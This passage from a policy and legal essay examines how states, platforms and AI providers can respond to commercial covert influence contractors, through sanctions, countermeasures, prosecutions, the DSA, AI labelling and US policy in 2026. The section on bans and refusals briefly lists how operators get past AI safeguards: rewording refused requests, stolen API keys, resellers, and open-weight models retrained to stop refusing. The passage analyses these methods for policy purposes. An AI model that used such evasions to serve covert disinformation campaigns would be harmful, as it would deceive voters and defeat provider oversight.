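Exiles present a harder case. Suppose Corvian dissidents hire Harbour Lane to run accounts under false names because the police would arrest their relatives if they used their own. Arland could let real people use pseudonyms but ban accounts for invented people, and could keep the client's identity confidential. That would protect the dissidents, but the public would know less about them than it does about Piro. A leak from the licensing office could still endanger the dissidents.

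Governments have often used foreign-agent laws against their critics. Russia's 2012 law first covered organisations that received foreign money and did political work, and later amendments extended it to journalists and private individuals. Georgia adopted a law in 2025 that its government presented as a copy of FARA. The United States prosecuted the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois under FARA in 1951 over a peace campaign, though the judge acquitted him.

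A law on influence contractors could avoid the worst of this by applying only to firms paid to run a campaign for someone else, not to everyone who receives foreign money. A charity with a foreign grant that publishes under its own name would have nothing to register. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that imposed special duties on foreign-funded groups, so European courts can enforce some limits. Careful drafting gives less protection in a country without independent courts. Its government could also cite Arland's law as a precedent while passing a much broader one.

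### Moving abroad

An influence contractor can move abroad more easily than an arms manufacturer because it needs little more than laptops and clients. Spyware firms have already moved this way. Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder, moved operations to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating a surveillance van in 2019. The group also had companies in Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

Some contractors can escape a home state's rules without leaving the country, by moving staff to another company. After SCL collapsed, several of its senior people appeared at Emerdata, and the DCMS Committee worried that the same work was continuing under another name. A source in St Kitts said Nix had claimed that the old staff were still available for campaigns.

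A home state can deal with contractors that move abroad by regulating people as well as companies. The Swiss act already covers individuals who run a foreign firm from Switzerland, and the South African act applies to South African citizens abroad. Moving can also make a contractor less attractive to clients, who pay partly for contacts, discretion and a respectable address. These rules would still not reach a firm with foreign owners and staff in a state unwilling to act.

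The history of foreign bribery law is moderately encouraging. After the United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, American companies complained that their European rivals could still pay bribes, and countries took twenty years to agree on a convention. Its members now review one another's enforcement. If Britain, Israel, France, Canada and the United States adopted similar rules for influence contractors, the rules would cover most of the best-documented firms outside Russia and China, though firms elsewhere would presumably take some of the business.

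### When the home state is also a client

The most serious political obstacle is that governments buy influence services themselves. Israel's diaspora ministry reportedly hired STOIC, and *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) describes large Israeli spending on campaigns to change the answers users get from AI platforms. Britain hired SCL to train its military staff. Such a government may exempt its own contracts from the law, or license a firm's foreign work because that work suits its diplomacy, as Israel could do with Pegasus.

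An independent licensing body would help, especially if it had to report secret government contracts to a parliamentary committee. Purchasing limits would address the problem more directly, but the Paragon contract shows that a government can easily change its mind when it wants the product.

A law that exempted the government's own contracts would be hypocritical but could still cover private clients and foreign governments. Nobody has shown that France hired LKM, that Turkey hired BBS or that Israel ordered BlackCore's campaign against the French candidates. If the home state was not the client in such a case, it could demand the client's name without exposing an operation of its own.

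## What can a targeted state do if the home state will not act?

If Arland refuses to ask Harbour Lane who its client is, Corvia can still bring a claim against a state, retaliate by lawful means, impose sanctions on the firm or prosecute anyone it can reach. It can also work through the platforms and AI providers the firm uses. A claim against a state is the hardest option because Corvia would usually have to prove who hired the firm. Sanctions and account bans need much less proof, but they haven't stopped the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow firm that helps run the Doppelganger campaign.

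### What Corvia can demand

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that commits a wrongful act must end it, if it is continuing, and make full reparation. If Belmark sent voters a false polling date, Corvia could claim compensation for measurable costs, such as those of correcting the notices or holding the vote again. Those costs can be large, as when Romania had to repeat its 2024 presidential election after its constitutional court annulled the first round, partly because of a manipulative online campaign for one candidate. To recover the cost of a repeat election, a state would have to prove that another state's campaign had led to the annulment.

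The damage from lies about a candidate is harder to value in money. For such injuries, the articles provide for "satisfaction", which can be an acknowledgement, an expression of regret or a formal apology. An admission from Belmark would be valuable in itself, because Corvians would learn who had been talking to them.

Corvia could demand that Arland investigate the firm and share its findings, which would probably help Corvia more than money. But Arland may deny that it owes Corvia any such duty.

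### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoing state comply. Suppose a treaty lets Belmark's national airline land in Corvia. If Belmark is responsible for the false polling notices, Corvia may suspend the landing rights until Belmark makes reparation. Corvia must first ask Belmark to comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights. Britain doesn't accept that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation, because a warning could expose the responding state's capabilities.

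The countermeasure has to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Corvia can't use force or violate basic human rights. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted most of the Danube's water in response to Hungary's breach of a dam treaty. Belmark would raise the same objection if Corvia responded to a fake newspaper with a few hundred readers by grounding an airline.

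A mistake about the client would be more serious. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If a shipping company turned out to have hired Harbour Lane, Belmark would have done nothing wrong, so Corvia's countermeasures would have broken the aviation treaty.

Corvia might prefer to break into Harbour Lane's servers and delete the fake accounts, but the servers are in Arland. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the original wrong, so Corvia's case against Belmark, however strong, wouldn't excuse a violation of Arland's rights unless Arland had breached a duty of its own. The United States didn't have this problem in November 2018, when its Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg during the midterm elections. Russia was the agency's home state and, in the American view, the government behind its work.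 President Donald Trump later confirmed the operation, but the United States doesn't appear to have defended it publicly as a countermeasure.

A small state might want its allies to take countermeasures on its behalf. The Commission left open whether they may. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, while France took the opposite view the same year.

### Expulsions and other unfriendly acts

Corvia can respond with retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but lawful. It can expel Belmark's diplomats, refuse visas, cancel a summit or end voluntary aid. Because these acts are already lawful, Corvia can take them without first proving a breach, so retorsion suits cases in which the law is unclear or the best evidence is secret.

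In December 2016 the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian compounds, partly in response to Russia's campaign around that year's election. Russian organisations ran campaigns around later American elections, so the expulsions did not deter them for long.

Governments also hesitate to retaliate when they want something else from the other state. In July 2026 Trump alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election, though the actions he cited involved acquiring voter rolls legally. He did not publicly raise Chinese meddling when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* Allies are even harder to punish. France has publicly asked Israel for help over BlackCore, but expelling Israeli diplomats over a contractor with no known link to their government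 would be hard to justify.

### Why a court is rarely available

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and France, Israel, Turkey, the United States, Russia and China don't accept its jurisdiction in general. Some treaties they have joined send particular disputes to the court, but none of the widely used ones clearly covers a covert influence campaign. The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints between its member states, but Russia left that system in 2022 and Israel was never part of it.

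Winning may not bring quick payment either. In 1949, the court ordered Albania to compensate Britain for the *Corfu Channel* explosions, but the two governments didn't settle the debt until 1992.

Corvians could sue in their own courts, but foreign states are usually immune there for acts of government. In 2019 an American judge dismissed the Democratic Party's lawsuit against Russia over the hacking of its emails for this reason. A private contractor has less protection. In 2021 an American appeals court held that the spyware firm NSO could not claim the immunity of the governments it served, and WhatsApp, which had sued NSO, later won its case. A smeared candidate could therefore sue a firm like Harbour Lane without proving who hired it. But the candidate would need to identify the people behind the fake accounts, and might need a court in Arland to enforce the judgment.

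### Have sanctions stopped the Social Design Agency?

Sanctions let a government act against the contractor itself. The government usually freezes any assets the firm holds in its territory and forbids its own citizens and companies to do business with the firm. SDA is a good test of how well sanctions work because three Western authorities have listed it and Meta has continued to track its work.

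| Date | Who acted | Against whom | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | EU | SDA, its sister company Structura, ANO Dialog and SDA's founder, among others | Support for actions against Ukraine |
| March 2024 | United States | SDA, Structura and the head of each | A campaign directed by Russia's Presidential Administration |
| September 2024 | United States | 32 internet domains | Money-laundering and trademark law |
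| October 2024 | Britain | SDA, two other Russian agencies and three senior figures | Attempts to undermine Ukraine and its democracy |

The EU's list contained seven people and five organisations, including Inforos, a front for Russian military intelligence that had set up more than 270 online news outlets. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) describes SDA as a key actor in creating fake websites that impersonated European media and public bodies. But the governments listed the firm for supporting Russia's war on Ukraine, so they didn't have to decide whether deceiving German or French readers was unlawful. In October 2024, the EU added a separate set of sanctions for Russian destabilisation, including information manipulation.

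The other two governments tied the firm more directly to the Russian state. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) named SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, and Structura's chief executive, Nikolai Tupikin. In *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*, the UK government described SDA as "tasked and funded directly by the Russian State" and accused it of trying to incite protests against Ukraine across Europe. These statements are political attributions, and the governments did not need a court to accept them before freezing any assets.

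SDA was still running Doppelganger in 2026. According to Meta, the campaign had come to rely on volume by late 2024. Its operators bought advertisements that showed a little text over a picture. They did not link to outside websites or try to build an audience. Meta says its systems usually blocked the advertisements before anybody saw them. The advertisements stopped suddenly in late January 2026, then returned in March with Hungary as a new target before its election. In late May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

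SDA also experimented with smaller campaigns. Under its rules against banned operators returning, Meta removed several groups of accounts linked to the firm. One group, with ten Facebook accounts, seven pages and four Instagram accounts, promoted invented news brands such as "Pulse Media UA" to readers in the EU and Ukraine. About 1,300 accounts followed its pages. Its advertisements sent people through chains of redirects and showed different material in different places, as Doppelganger's had in 2023 and 2024.

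ANO Dialog, the state-linked organisation on the same EU list, took a more active role abroad after the EU sanctioned it. Meta removed 51 accounts and pages that ANO Dialog had used to promote a Russian-Armenian billionaire and the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's election in June 2026. The network also courted Armenians in Germany, France and the United States. One persona, "Ani", was a 25-year-old who claimed to split her time between Berlin and Yerevan and to offer honest opinions about Armenia.

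The Treasury says that sanctions are meant to bring about "a positive change in behavior". By that measure, the sanctions on SDA have failed so far. They may have made its work more expensive, but the evidence is not enough to separate their effect from that of Meta's own blocking, which Meta credits with lowering the quality of the campaigns. The month-long pause in early 2026 is weak evidence that sanctions work, because it came more than two years after the EU's listing and Meta gave no reason for it.

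The domain seizures had a more direct effect because the operators lost the use of those 32 addresses. But the operators kept their staff and client, and a replacement address costs very little.

SDA is also an unusually difficult target for sanctions because its main client is in the same city and can pay it in roubles. Harbour Lane would be easier to hurt because it needs foreign clients and a bank that will accept their money, and its staff may want to travel. NSO's financial trouble after the United States blacklisted it suggests that this kind of pressure works better on a commercial firm, although NSO had other problems at the time.

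### A Russian organisation with its own AI server

On 31 December 2024 the United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury's announcement, reproduced in USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*, said that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had directed CGE's staff in operations aimed at the 2024 American presidential election, and that the GRU had paid for much of the work. If the Treasury is right, CGE's campaign would be easier to attribute to Russia than most contractors' work, because the state both directed and funded it.

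CGE used generative AI to write false stories quickly and spread them across at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites appeared to corroborate one another. CGE also manipulated a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

CGE ran its AI tools on a server it had built itself, so that foreign hosting companies couldn't block the work. It had therefore prepared for the pressure that AI providers and hosting companies can apply. The GRU gave CGE and helpers in the United States money to maintain the server and the websites, and to help pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. Sanctions could still affect the helpers, since Americans who dealt with CGE after the listing risked breaking the law.

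### Contractors in friendly states

The EU has sanctioned organisations in friendly countries, but in the prominent cases it accused them of serving Russian interests. It sanctioned Voice of Europe, a news site run from Prague, in 2024 and AFA Medya, a media company in Turkey, in 2025. Neither was known for selling campaigns to a range of clients. None of the best-known commercial contractors in Israel, France, Canada, Turkey or the United States appears to have faced comparable sanctions.

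Diplomacy probably explains much of this, but the wording of the rules matters too. The United States listed CGE under a 2018 executive order on election interference, which covers the acts of foreign governments and people working for them. The order would not cover an Israeli firm that targeted an American election for a private client. American officials would therefore have to identify the client before using it, as Corvia would before making a claim under international law.

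The spyware trade offers a precedent. In March 2024 the United States sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and companies in his group, including some in Greece and Ireland. A government can therefore sanction a contractor based in an allied country. But Meta was still removing accounts connected with Intellexa in 2026, and it reports that spyware sellers have returned under new names and through subsidiaries after sanctions or lawsuits.

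### Prosecuting people abroad

In the best-known prosecution, the American special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged 13 Russians and three companies in February 2018 over the Internet Research Agency's work. No American law prohibited a foreigner from posting opinions under a false name, so Mueller's main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that enforce rules on foreign campaign spending, foreign agents and visas. Some defendants were also charged with bank fraud and identity theft. Prosecutors elsewhere could use the same approach, since covert campaigns often involve forged documents, stolen identities or false payment details.

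One of the companies, Concord Management, hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty. As a defendant it could demand to see the prosecution's evidence, but it had no staff to imprison or obvious assets to seize in the United States. In March 2020, weeks before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord and a related company. The department said Concord was using the case to obtain sensitive information without any real risk of punishment. The charges against the agency and the 13 individuals remained, but none of them has stood trial. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the most prominent defendant, died in a plane crash in 2023.

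The indictment told the public a great deal about how the agency worked, but it didn't stop everyone connected with the agency from running influence operations. In 2026 Meta traced a network of 41 accounts, pages and groups to Russians, some of whom had previously been suspected of ties to the agency. About 64,600 accounts followed the network's pages, and its operators had spent around $27,600 on advertisements. They used some of their videos to try to influence court proceedings over an extradition request in the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. This looks like work for a private client, though Meta did not name one.

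Extradition is the main obstacle in such cases. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. France could ask Israel to hand over a suspect because both have joined the European Convention on Extradition. However, the conduct must normally be a sufficiently serious crime in both countries. Forgery or fraud would probably qualify, but being paid to run fake accounts that pose as citizens might not, unless the home state had specifically banned it.

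A target state has a better chance of acting against people on its own territory. France's Duthion-M'Barki investigation concerns suspected foreign interference through influence campaigns in France. It is named after Jean-Pierre Duthion, a lobbyist, and Rachid M'Barki, the BFM TV presenter in the clip that Team Jorge used as a sample of its work. In October 2026 a second judge, Nicolas Baietto, joined Serge Tournaire on the case. A lobbyist, a member of parliament and a journalist are under formal investigation, according to La Lettre's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026). In France this means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against them, not that they have been convicted.

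French judges can question these suspects and search their homes without help from Israel or any other government. France may also be able to prosecute a corrupt payment without learning who ultimately funded it, because the person who took the money and the intermediary who paid it can each commit an offence. But the case began in 2023 and has not reached trial. A contractor that writes everything with AI and publishes it through its own fake accounts doesn't need to bribe a presenter, so there may be nobody in the target state to arrest.

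### Making platforms do more

Even if courts cannot reach a contractor, a targeted state can regulate the social media platforms where the contractor needs accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. They must assess each year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also give approved researchers access to data, according to The Regulatory Review. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

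In 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation, and against TikTok over Romania's election. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Poor archives and obstacles to research make contractors harder to trace, because outsiders use advertising records and platform data to connect accounts that a firm wants to look unrelated.

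The law covers the platform's conduct, so the Commission doesn't have to find out who paid for a campaign or persuade the home state to help. But the contractor's only reason to stop is the cost of replacing its accounts, which is low. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell later as accounts with a history. A small state outside the EU would struggle to copy the law, because a platform could leave its market more easily than Europe's.

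### What AI labels would add

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on companies that make or use AI systems. Providers must mark AI-generated material in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for these labelling rules to take effect, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with the rule on marking.

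These rules apply to any organisation established in the EU that uses an AI system in its work. A French agency like LKM would therefore seem to have to label its articles even for readers in Congo, which makes the AI Act more useful as a home-state rule than the EU's law on political advertising. The rules came too late to cover the articles LKM published in 2025. An agency could also try to avoid labelling by claiming that an editor had checked each article, and officials would then have to show that the editor didn't exist.

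A label would also leave out who paid for the content, which is the most important fact. Harbour Lane could truthfully mark every article in its fake Corvian newspaper as AI-generated and still conceal Belmark's payment.

### Bans, refusals and open-weight models

AI providers can act faster than a government. They can ban a contractor's account, train their models to refuse its requests and warn other companies. OpenAI's tip to Meta about the supposedly Israeli Burke Institute shows that such warnings work. A warning can reach a company in another country within a day, whereas a request for legal assistance between governments often takes months.

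Bans and refusals have a worse record, because some operators, such as BBS's, have reworded refused requests and others have switched models. A banned customer might also use someone else's account. In one cybercrime case, Anthropic found that hackers had stolen a victim's access key to an AI service and used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An influence contractor could do the same, or buy access through a reseller.

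A contractor can avoid bans by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then can't close the contractor's account or read its prompts, and the contractor can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that a Russian network supported by CGE was using modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 in this way. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, but this hardly matters for fake comments and news articles, which models from 2024 could already write well enough.

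If contractors move to open-weight models, AI providers will ban fewer of them and target states will lose evidence. The prompts that exposed LKM and BBS exist because both companies used a commercial service. Stricter bans could push more careful contractors towards tools that leave no record with an outside company. Providers still have good reason to ban these contractors, since knowingly serving a covert campaign would be worse, but they can preserve the logs and share them with investigators before closing an account.

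### The United States in 2026

American policy matters to other target states because Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and many of the hosting companies that contractors use are in the United States. The country has no general law on covert influence operations. The Regulatory Review describes American enforcement as reactive and case by case, with prosecutors relying on sanctions law, money-laundering statutes and the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

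These laws can still stop a particular network. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm on X whose AI-generated personas included "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", who were presented as ordinary Americans. But authorities must start over with each case, and nobody has a general duty to look for the next network. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to issue binding rules on AI-generated campaign material. Such rules wouldn't have applied to a private firm running personas from abroad, because the commission's authority covers candidates and their agents.

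Some US states, including California, require automated accounts to identify themselves as automated. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review lists these disclosure laws among the task force's possible targets. In March the White House advised Congress against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

The federal government has also closed or reduced the offices that used to warn others about foreign campaigns. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information with local officials and social media companies. One reason given in her order was to end "risks of further weaponization", Michigan Public reported. The State Department closed its centre for countering foreign propaganda. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost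 about a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). ProPublica found that all of CISA's election specialists were eventually fired or transferred.

The last office devoted to the subject was the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which served the intelligence agencies. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other offices would absorb its work. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* describes this as dismantling the centre. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, defended the changes at CISA, telling ProPublica that the agency had departed from its legal mission and engaged in "electioneering".

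Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, US intelligence agencies were still tracking familiar Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that cooperation with industry had also weakened. The companies can still warn one another, but they can't see intercepted messages or bank records, which are the evidence most likely to identify a client.

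The US Constitution limits what a future government could do about foreign influence contractors. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a contractor in Moscow or Tel Aviv couldn't rely on the amendment. But it also protects Americans' right to receive material from abroad. In 1965 the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it, so Congress would struggle to keep a foreign contractor's articles from Americans who wanted to read them.

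Officials' warnings to platforms raise a different problem, because a platform may feel pressure to remove Americans' posts as well. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing. It did not decide how far officials may go, so any administration that rebuilt the FBI task force would have to work out for itself when a warning becomes coercion.
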